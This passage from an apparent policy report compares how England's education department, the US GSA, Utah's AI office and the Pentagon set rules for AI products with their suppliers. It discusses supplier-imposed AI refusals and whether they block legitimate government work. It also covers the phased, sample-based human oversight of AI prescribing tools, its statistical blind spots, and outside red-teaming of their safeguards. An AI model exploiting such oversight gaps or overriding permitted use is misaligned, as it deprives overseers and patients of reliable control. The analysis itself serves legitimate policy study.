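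The timing suggests that pupils played a smaller role. Connected by Data (2025) asked for pupils' views by 15 December 2025 to inform an international summit in January. The department published the standards at that summit, five weeks after the deadline. Officials may have seen earlier results, but they had probably begun drafting four detailed sections before the last pupils replied. The pupils' views may have given officials more confidence in duties they were already considering.

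The pupils also wanted proof that tools were safe, accurate and fair before schools used them, with assurance from the government and a say for students. The department did not meet this request. The duties under design and testing are the same in both texts and leave the testing to suppliers. Davies calls for another update to give the government and students a stronger role in deciding when a tool is ready. The new text follows the pupils' wishes on chatbot behaviour much more closely than their wishes on the approval process.

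The Department for Education has changed its explanation for the update. According to govdiff (2026), a site that records edits to government web pages, the first change note attributed the update to "legal changes to the Online Safety Act" and emerging risks from generative AI. The note now on the department's page lists the four new sections on harm but gives no reason for them. New law can explain the longer passage about the Online Safety Act under filtering, but little else. The sections on cognitive development, emotional development and mental health cite no legislation, whereas all seven older sections do.

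Emerging risks are a better explanation. Phillipson, in *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, pointed to high-profile cases that had raised fears of a link between chatbots and self-harm. She also cited research finding that chatbots with human-like social cues can lead children to trust them too much and disclose too much. The department had carried out a second literature review and more expert interviews in 2025. It would have had good reason to add a section on mental health even without speaking to pupils.

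Suppliers also took part in the revision. The department's timeline in *Generative AI in Education* lists technology companies only before the first version, but Teachmate says its executives helped refine the text after that version came out, so the timeline doesn't fully show whom officials heard from. Teachmate describes its product as a platform for teachers, and three of the four new sections on harm apply only to products for pupils. The company could therefore support most of the new duties while changing little in its own product, whereas a company selling chatbots for pupils would have to redesign its product.

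The revision shows that a department can work closely with suppliers and still publish rules that many of their products probably fail. It reveals much less about why the first version did not regulate how chatbots behave with children. Companies may have discouraged officials from doing so, or officials may not have thought of it in 2024.

### GSA's March draft

GSA's clause, 552.239-7001, binds the contractor, which is the company that signs with the government. The contractor may be the AI supplier, or a consultancy or reseller that builds on the supplier's model.

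GSA released a draft of the clause on 6 March 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's limits on military use. GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of pre-negotiated contracts from which federal agencies buy. According to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026), GSA issued the draft through its process for updating those contracts instead of formal rulemaking. It gave companies two weeks to comment and later extended the period to four.

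Much of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March text, concerned protecting government data, for example by barring contractors from using it to train their models. But two provisions dealt with what federal staff could do with the product. The government would have a licence to use the AI system for any lawful purpose, and the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" on the basis of the contractor's or AI company's discretionary policies.

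A supplier's acceptable use policy might forbid customers to use its chatbot to build profiles of named individuals. If an agency could lawfully build such profiles, the supplier could not have used its policy to make the chatbot refuse. GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain their models or alter the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Refusals that came from training could presumably have stayed, but the supplier would have had to switch off filters and instructions it had added to enforce its policy.

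These provisions were almost the opposite of co-writing, because they would have removed the supplier's usage rules from the contract and left only the law. But the last paragraph of the March draft let the agency and the contractor agree to revise both provisions when the agency placed an order. A supplier with enough bargaining power could have negotiated its limits back in, one order at a time, and the public might never have seen the revised terms.

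### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA published its second draft in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 17 June and received more than 75 comments by the 3 August deadline. It then issued the clause as a class deviation, a standing departure from its own purchasing regulations, in a memo updated on 28 September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that officials could use the clause in new contracts at once and also change existing ones.

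The clause became mandatory on 19 October. GSA scheduled its addition to the Multiple Award Schedule for 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of comments, so the final language may change.

The table draws on both those accounts and on *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), which compares the two drafts.

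| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government may use the AI for | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes in the contract or order | No further change reported |
| Refusals based on the supplier's policies | Forbidden | Ban removed | No further change reported |
| Foreign AI | Forbidden, including components | Contractors "maximize the use of" US-controlled models; low-risk foreign components allowed | Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules on for fully open models or open-source components |
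| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for all AI service providers | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Contractor's liability for the cost of removing a failed tool | Reasonable costs, no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | Cap of 25% of the order |
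| AI inside word processors and similar products | Covered | Common commercial products excluded | Covered where AI is a material feature |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |

Most of the changes favour contractors, but those in the last two rows favour the government. The June draft also removed the right to renegotiate terms order by order. Any adjustment now needed written authorisation from the contracting officer, the official who signs for the government. This made special deals harder to get, which is probably good for the public, though suppliers lost flexibility.

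Every version includes much the same duty for contractors, who must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases biased outputs, weakens safeguards or makes the system less truthful. The word "materially" weakens this duty because the contractor is usually the first to judge whether a change is large enough to report.

### Matching the changes to the comments

Pullin and colleagues report that industry immediately criticised the March draft for its broad scope, its ban on foreign components and its unlimited licence. GSA changed all three. PSC, the contractors' association, had sent comments on 20 March, and in August it welcomed the narrower licence and the new approach to foreign ownership. Pullin and colleagues think GSA was visibly responding to industry, which is consistent with the timing. But so many companies raised the same objections that nobody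 can tell whose comments led to the changes.

GSA may also have asked for more in the March draft than it wanted. An agency that expects to compromise has a reason to open with harsh terms, and its later concessions then make the other side look more influential than it was. However, GSA's stated reason for the revisions was to reduce duplicated work, clarify duties and make the clause commercially workable.

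Dropping the ban on refusals restored some of the supplier's power over usage rules. Under the June draft, a supplier's acceptable use policy could presumably again limit what federal staff did with a chatbot, as long as it didn't conflict with the clause. That could protect the public if a supplier refuses to help with something harmful that Congress has not made illegal. It could also block legitimate work under a policy that no voter or official approved. Evidence that GSA gave way to industry therefore doesn't by itself show capture, which under Carpenter and Moss's definition requires a shift away from the public interest.

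Under an executive order, an agency may not buy an AI model unless it complies with "unbiased AI principles", which cover political neutrality. GSA first asked contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that their systems followed these principles, and in June it dropped the commercial-efforts qualification. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections to the June draft, including to these principles and to its treatment of open-source AI.

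Four civil society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, also objected to the principles in a joint letter. GSA then removed most of the language. Contractors and civil liberties groups wanted much the same thing, so the change is weak evidence of either group's influence. The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which worries Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, quoted in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). McSherry doesn't know exactly what the phrase means, and a contractor might not either.

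Two requests from the summer match the final text more closely. Nvidia wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA had proposed separate duties for companies that develop, operate, integrate or provide AI models. In the final text, it dropped all four categories and applied the duties to subcontractors that handle government data. This closely follows Nvidia's principle, though PSC had also objected to the proposal. It complained that the duties were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

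The clearest match involves Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University. The March draft mentioned "government usage context" without defining it. At a public session in July, Tillipman proposed three questions for deciding which information needs protection: whether it exists because the government used the tool, whether it shows how the government operates, and whether someone could work that out by combining many records, even if no single record reveals it.

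The final clause defines the term in nearly the same way. Under this definition, a log showing that an agency's staff had suddenly begun asking about one foreign port could need protection even if each question was harmless. Tillipman publicly proposed an unusual test, and GSA adopted a very similar one within three months. This is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the English record, though the proposal did not come from a supplier.

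GSA also turned down some requests, including Palantir's request to withdraw the rule. PSC had asked for a phased timeline, but GSA made the clause mandatory three weeks after updating its memo. It gave contractors an exception for fully open models, whose code, training data and weights are all public, but not for models with only public weights. In June, GSA had excluded common products such as word processors, but it later brought AI-enabled document tools back under the clause, a change that companies selling office software are unlikely to have wanted.

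### What an outsider can check

England's rules became stricter after officials heard from pupils and more experts, while GSA's mostly became looser after it heard from contractors. This fits the idea that rules move towards the views of whoever officials listen to. But England also started with a light draft and GSA with a strict one, so each had more room to move in the direction it took.

The American record is much easier to check. Anyone can read the summer comments on a public website, see which company asked for what, and check whether it appears in the final clause. Readers can also see whom the commenters represent. For instance, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) state that its members account for a significant share of sales through GSA contracts. A journalist can use the docket as a starting point,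 though it doesn't record phone calls or private meetings.

In England, an outsider can learn the names of some of the companies and the dates of the main stages. There seems to be no public record of what Google or Microsoft asked for in 2024, what officials refused, or what Teachmate's executives contributed to the second version. A reader can use the names to decide whose products to consider when looking for gaps in the text, but not to determine whether a company argued for a stricter or weaker rule.

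Neither government makes its versions easy to compare. Davies had to find an archived copy of the 2025 English text to see what had changed. Copies of that text also differ. One, generated from the Department for Education's page on 23 January 2025, applied the main filtering duty to "products used for filtering", while another applies it to generative AI products in general. Read literally, the narrower wording would have exempted an ordinary chatbot from the main duty. It was probably a mistake, but the page's update history lists no correction.

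GSA (2026) wrote in its memo that it did not expect to publish line-by-line changes to its regulations, and encouraged people to use AI tools to compare the texts. AI tools can do that quite well, but it would be odd to rely on one supplier's chatbot to find out what other suppliers had changed in the rules for chatbots when GSA could publish a marked-up copy at almost no cost.

The public docket also doesn't cover the period when the government's position changed most. GSA dropped the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals after the spring comments, which it had collected through the less formal process for updating contracts. An even earlier text may have existed, since the March draft is labelled "FEB 2026" and *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) dates the initial draft to January. If GSA showed a version to anyone before March, those readers had a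 chance to shape the first public text, just as technology companies had in England.

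## Utah's agreements with AI prescribing companies

Utah has published much more about how it writes rules with suppliers than England or GSA has. Its signed contracts, the proposals the companies drafted, and a sharp exchange of letters between two state bodies are all public. Several of the contracts cover AI products that renew or issue prescriptions, so someone could be injured if a rule is too lenient.

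### How Utah suspends a rule for one company

In Utah only a licensed clinician may renew a prescription, with narrow exceptions such as a pharmacist's emergency refill. A company whose software renewed prescriptions would be practising without a licence. In 2024 the state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it offer companies regulatory mitigation agreements. In each agreement, the state promises not to enforce named requirements, such as licensing rules, against one company's product for a limited time, in return for agreed safeguards.

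According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, both the office and the head of the agency that regulates the activity must sign an agreement. For prescriptions, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. Neither body can change the rule for anyone outside the agreement. The first term lasts at most 12 months, and the office may grant up to two 12-month extensions. The main purpose of an agreement is to gather evidence on whether Utah should change the rule permanently.

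The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy divides the process into eight steps.

1. The office and the company have an informal conversation, which either can start.
2. The company submits a short proposal of 2 to 10 pages.
3. They meet to discuss it, and the office brings in the agencies concerned.
4. The company writes its extended proposal. Office staff review it first and then send it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public-health experience.
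5. The office and the company discuss the reviewers' findings, and the company may have to revise its text.
6. The company lets officials try the product, and hands over its test cases, insurance policy and customer terms.
7. The two sides negotiate the main body of the contract and its schedules.
8. Both sides sign.

The outside reviewers join at step four, after the company and the office have settled what the product is for. They can point out a weak safeguard, but they are less likely to ask whether the state should be testing something else. The company chose the subject of the first prescribing pilot. "Doctronic has come with their proposal around prescription refills," the office's director, Zachary Boyd, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Boyd considered refills an interesting public-health problem, so the office might have picked them anyway. But the company's work may still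 have moved refills ahead of other projects, as Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict.

By the eleventh month, the company must send the office a report on the pilot, in which it can request an extension or a change in the law. One company can therefore draft the terms of its own exemption, measure how well they work, and propose legislation to make them permanent.

### What Doctronic and the state signed

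Doctronic runs a free AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The company and the two state bodies signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on 23 and 24 October 2025, with the word "draft" still in its heading. The service went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. The public learned of it on 6 January from a Utah Department of Commerce press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The department described the agreement as a "groundbreaking partnership", although its terms disclaim any endorsement of the product.

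To use the service, a patient proves her identity through an outside company and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic looks for a more recent version of the prescription in Surescripts, a database of dispensed drugs. The AI asks why she takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

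Under Schedule A of the contract, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the AI renews a prescription under the contract. The schedule also exempts the AI from the usual requirement that telehealth providers create a medical record and make it available to the patient.

The division also promised not to discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, because the contract preserves their legal remedies. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office describes this doctor as "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and says the licensing standards for such doctors are untouched, which is hard to reconcile with the licensing authority's agreement not to enforce several of them.

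Schedule B is Doctronic's own proposal. Doctronic uses several of its ten pages to promote the product, which it calls "the world's best artificial intelligence health assistant". The schedule also has legal force. Utah requires telehealth providers to document a patient's history and symptoms and to make referrals when medically necessary. Under the contract, Doctronic's AI meets these duties if it follows the workflow and escalation steps that the company wrote in Schedule B.

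Some steps are precise, such as the technical standard for checking identity, but others leave the company a lot of discretion. The AI must pass a case to a doctor when the case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but Schedule B doesn't give the thresholds. An official would have to ask Doctronic for them before checking whether it had broken this rule.

State officials later said that medical reviewers had suggested many changes before launch and that the pilot incorporated many of them. Outsiders can see only the final proposal, so they can't check how much the reviewers changed. The contract requires the office to treat Doctronic's application as a protected record.

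Schedule C lists the 192 drugs that the AI may renew. They range from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants and blood thinners. Doctronic recommended the list, and Utah clinicians had several riskier drugs removed before launch. Controlled substances, such as opioids, were never on it.

The state kept several powers. Doctronic must report each month how many renewals its AI accepted and refused, how many of these a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also pass on complaints, redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases, and any patient harm of which it "becomes aware". The office can demand extra safeguards, and its director can amend the proposal in Schedule B in writing. But another clause requires both parties to sign any modification, so it is unclear whether the director can do so alone.

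Either side can end the contract at any time for any reason, which is probably the state's strongest power. For now, a patient who loses Doctronic can go back to asking a doctor for refills, but cancelling will get harder if the service grows and many patients with no regular doctor come to rely on it.

The evidence before launch was thin. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits, co-written by the company's chief executive, Matt Pavelle. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. According to Medical Economics (2026), Utah officials said this analysis helped inform their decision to go ahead. But urgent-care doctors mostly treat new complaints, while a renewal requires judging whether a long-standing treatment still suits the patient. A March analysis in JAMA Health Forum found meaningful guardrails in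 the pilot but limited evidence from before deployment, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

### Three phases and no pass mark

Doctors' supervision of the AI loosens in three phases under Schedule B. For the first 250 patients, a licensed doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every renewal afterwards. From then on they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

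Schedule B also names benchmarks for each phase, including the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, but it sets no numerical threshold for any of them. If doctors had disagreed with the AI in a fifth of cases, the signed text would not have required the pilot to stay in phase one after the 250th patient. The office could have stepped in, but it would have had to decide for itself how much disagreement was too much.

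The office denies on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page that companies set their own safety benchmarks. A company may propose benchmarks, but the office and the regulating agency must approve them, and the agreed standard is then public. For Doctronic, the public standard is a list of things to measure.

The office later changed how it counts the first 250 cases. According to the same page, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications advances separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves. Both versions count prescriptions, whereas the signed text counts patients, who may each have several prescriptions. The office gives no date for the change, and the published documents show only that it came after the signing and no later than late October 2026.

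The new count is an improvement. Under the old one, doctors could have stopped checking blood-thinner renewals in advance after 250 patients had renewed blood-pressure pills, even if no doctor had reviewed a blood-thinner renewal. Schedule C sorts its drugs into nine classes. If these are the groups the office means, doctors will have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions, 250 in each class, before all nine classes leave phase one.

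Even so, 250 cases are too few to reveal rare errors. If doctors check 250 renewals and find no dangerous mistake, the true rate could still be as high as one in 83, because a tool with that error rate would get through 250 cases without a dangerous mistake about one time in twenty. After 1,250 cases without a dangerous mistake, the limit falls to about one in 400. Doctronic's first two phases could therefore rule out a tool that makes a dangerous mistake once in fifty prescriptions, but confirming a rate as low as one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prescriptions with no such mistake.

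### The medical board objects

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the office to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision in which a doctor reassesses the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without this reassessment patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also wrote that financial motives had overridden the duty to have medical professionals review such programmes first.

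Schedule B had given the state medical board a role in the pilot six months earlier, but it seems nobody told the board. In the schedule, Doctronic wrote that it would share its benchmark results with the board, and that refills were a good starting point because the board could learn from them and make policy.

Mark Steinagel, head of the licensing division, and Boyd, head of the AI office, replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and added in a footnote that writing it outside a public meeting sidestepped the state's open-meetings law. They denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal.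 They refused to suspend the pilot, but invited the board to review the data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists.

Doctors were still checking every renewal in April, which was a good reason not to suspend the pilot. The AI adds little risk while a doctor approves each renewal, so stopping the pilot would have protected few people. The checks were a weaker response to the board's other worries, because they were due to end and the board wanted a say before then. Steinagel and Boyd also did not mention that these doctors worked with Doctronic.

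The earlier specialist review could not fully replace the board, because the office chose the specialists and they gave their advice in private. The board could object in public, which made it more like the third party that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted in such negotiations, but it had neither the data nor a seat until the pilot was running. The board has since set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

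### Health records, liability and riskier drugs

Two weeks after the exchange, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took up some of the criticism in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The main question was whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but a health record may also show that the patient has developed kidney disease or become pregnant, or that a doctor stopped the drug last month.

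The office considered three options. It could forbid renewals unless Doctronic obtained the record or the patient accepted a free telehealth visit. It could require Doctronic to recommend one of these and note why any patients declined. Or it could leave the terms unchanged. The office recommended the second option.

The office's best argument was that ordinary practice often falls short of the ideal too. Pharmacists in Utah can already give emergency refills from dispensing records, and a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refills with little review of each. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider, so a strict rule might shut out the patients the pilot could help most. The office also wanted to learn why patients refuse to share their records.

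Other parts of the office's case are weaker. The office conceded that missing information matters most in managing long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients need. It relied partly on doctors checking every renewal, but those checks end with phase one. It also reasoned that the drug list already excluded medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed requiring recent laboratory results for three blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list.

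The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state had been careful to preserve patients' right to sue, but these terms could have made that right nearly worthless if a court upheld them. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Under the eight-step process, officials see a company's customer terms before signing, so either this step was added after the Doctronic agreement or officials missed the clause.

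Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had publicly objected to several drugs on the list. After consulting clinical experts, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. For patients on blood thinners, it proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before each refill, that the first supply last only 30 days, and that the patient see a doctor at about day 90. For steroids such as prednisone, it wanted to stop the AI from renewing short courses and to require regular visits for long-term users.

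Flecainide had passed the company's review and the state's specialist review. Outsiders objected to it within months, which is the best evidence that the board should have seen the list before launch. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from Doctronic's list.

### The first five months

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted an early assessment, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, when Doctronic's service had been live for about three months. By then the office had received two monthly reports, and neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. An outside team that attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. The office and Doctronic had agreed to collect core safety data first and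 leave most measures of benefit for later, so there was no robust evidence yet that the pilot helped anyone.

In May the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The AI passed the other 28% to a doctor (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*).

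Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72, and a doctor disagreed with six or seven of those. In phase one, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, but in phase three at least 90% would go out without a doctor's review.

These disagreements may matter less than they seem to. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, Utah officials reported that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system generally erred towards caution. If two doctors would also have disagreed about one recommendation in eleven, many of these cases were probably judgement calls. Doctronic had used a published scale to rate the risk in the disagreements it reported by spring, and rated it "minor-to-moderate" at worst.

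Doctronic produced nearly all of these figures. Its doctors decided whether the AI was right, and the company analysed the disagreements and compiled the monthly reports. The office has since begun an independent review, which could test the 91% figure by having outside doctors judge the same cases. Ideally, those doctors would decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, which could sway them as the random suggestions swayed Cain and Moore's students. A doctor reviewing a long list of sensible renewals may also start to approve them by habit.

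Perfect agreement between the AI and doctors would not show that patients were safe. If a patient's kidneys have failed since her last visit and neither the AI nor the doctor has her test results, both may renew a drug that now harms her, and their agreement would count as a success. She might then go to hospital without thinking to tell Doctronic, which can report only the harm it knows about.

The state could find such cases only by following patients through hospital and pharmacy records and comparing them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way. The comparison would be difficult because people who choose an AI service may be younger or healthier, or may have no doctor. Doctronic's defenders could fairly reply that nobody measures the safety of ordinary refills this closely either. The office cites an estimate that failing to take prescribed medicine is associated with about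 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A service that keeps people on their drugs could therefore save lives even if it makes some mistakes, but the five-month results don't show whether Doctronic's does.

### Legion Health and Nolla Health

Utah put firmer numbers into its later agreements. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants for stable patients, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives). It must pass a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce set an agreement rate of more than 98% for the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% for the next 1,000 (at most nine).

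Nolla Health's AI goes further, because it diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions. Its service starts at $4.99 a month. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the AI makes them up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The office describes this later sampling as monthly, covering at least 10% of cases. It also says that two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. Before the pilot can advance, the doctors must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not have missed any of the conditions that should make it stop.

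| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews common drugs | Renews psychiatric drugs | Diagnoses acne and prescribes creams and gels |
| Doctor checks before issue | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor checks every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
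| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed text | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Doctronic's 91% would have failed both of the other companies' tests. But its product covers far more drugs and illnesses, which gives doctors more to disagree about, so the lower figure doesn't make it the least safe of the three. The result may even suggest that Legion's test is too strict. If two doctors agree on refills only about as often as a doctor agrees with Doctronic's AI, they may not reach 98% either, unless psychiatric renewals are much simpler. If the test is too strict, a reviewer who works for the company may hesitate to record a fifth disagreement in 250 cases, knowing that it could stop the pilot from advancing.

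Nolla needs fewer than half as many advance checks as Doctronic, even though its AI starts treatments and Doctronic's continues them, which is usually less risky. This is probably because Nolla's drugs are milder, and a poorly chosen cream will usually do less harm than a poorly chosen heart drug. Nolla's AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

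Having two doctors check each case also directly measures how often doctors disagree with each other, which the Doctronic agreement did not require. But even if a hundred cases included no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The mistakes that matter most for Nolla, such as missing a pregnancy or mistaking another disease for acne, may be too rare to appear in so few patients.

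Utah's contract with Nolla's parent company also fixes problems that the first pilot, Doctronic's, exposed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars terms of service that limit liability for harm caused by the AI's output, and Nolla had to submit its terms before launch. Nolla's 12 months start when customers can use the product, whereas Doctronic's started at signing and ran for at least five weeks with no patients.

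Other changes favour the company. An amendment to the proposal now needs every party's signature, so the director can no longer claim the power to change it alone. Doctronic had to follow any safeguard the office prescribed, but Nolla has to follow only those in the agreement. Companies reasonably want to know what they are agreeing to. The office can still end the pilot at will, but that is a clumsy way to get one extra safeguard because it cancels the whole service.

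### Outside evaluators and a draft law

Utah announced Nolla's pilot on 5 October along with two others, which appear to be a refill service from August AI and physical therapy after childbirth from Expect Fitness. All three could eventually provide care plans or medication without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). The state also announced that day that it would work with third-party evaluators (Utah Department of Commerce, *Commerce News & Announcements*).

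Office-approved evaluators will vet new proposals. Technical auditors and academic health organisations will also examine de-identified records of the AI's decisions and try to break its safeguards. This is a much stronger check than having company doctors grade the company's AI. According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), the state has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test tools and report back.

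State approval of evaluators prevents a supplier from hiring just anyone to vouch for its product, but it doesn't determine who pays them or who picks one for each pilot.

The office needs the help. It told the medical board that it had about 40 new proposals to assess, which at 20 to 50 pages each would total 800 to 2,000 pages. Its outside advisers include academics, clinicians, a state legislator and a partner at an investment firm, most of whom presumably have other jobs. Wagner described this kind of overload, which can happen without suppliers intending it. Reading the proposals also won't establish whether the products work. The head of the Coalition for Health AI, whose strategy director is one of the advisers, considers proving that the tools work a bigger obstacle for the industry than policy, according to Hughes (2026), in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence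 gap*.

On 24 November the office published draft legislation with a stricter standard of supervision than its own pilots use. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that "meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate each output before it reaches the patient, with enough time and information to judge it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count. By this definition, Doctronic's AI would work without meaningful review from phase two onwards, and Nolla's from its second stage.

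The draft would make regulatory mitigation agreements, which are meant for temporary tests, the only way to run an autonomous medical AI in Utah. Every supplier would start by drafting its own proposal. Agreements are currently limited to three years, so the legislature would also have to decide what happens to a service that patients still use when it reaches that limit. Doctronic's first term ended in October, but Nonalgorithmic still described the pilot as running on 1 December, so the office has presumably extended it.

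The draft would also make whoever controls an autonomous system, including its developer, liable for malpractice as a health-care provider, and no agreement could waive that liability. In the advice model, this would reduce the supplier's bias towards light review, because the supplier would have to pay for the harm that skipped reviews cause. Liability works less well if the company could go bankrupt before paying, or if patients never find out that the AI's mistake harmed them.

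## Military contracts: who writes the limits and who enforces them

A company that helps write AI rules for schools or clinics usually gains from looser ones. In early 2026, however, the Pentagon objected that a supplier's limits were too strict. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes, while the Pentagon held that only the law should limit how it uses software it buys. The Pentagon shut Anthropic out, and OpenAI signed a contract with its own limits and a very different way of enforcing them.

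### How the negotiation broke down

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a looser acceptable use policy than ordinary customers had. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not at first treat these exclusions as a security risk, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million with both in force.

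| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses"; Anthropic gives up most of its restrictions but keeps the two exclusions |
| 9 January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
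| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces that the company is a supply-chain risk; OpenAI reaches its own agreement |
| 2 March | OpenAI announces extra terms on surveillance |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two federal courts |

Between December and March, Amodei and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, argued over the exclusions by email and traded draft contract language. The public can read about these exchanges only because the talks ended in a lawsuit and the government filed its records on an open docket.

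At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a risk to national security or to use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile. He chose the designation, the first for an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The day after Hegseth signed it, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

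### What OpenAI's contract limits

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines" for the Pentagon's use of its AI: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language it quotes sets narrower limits. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

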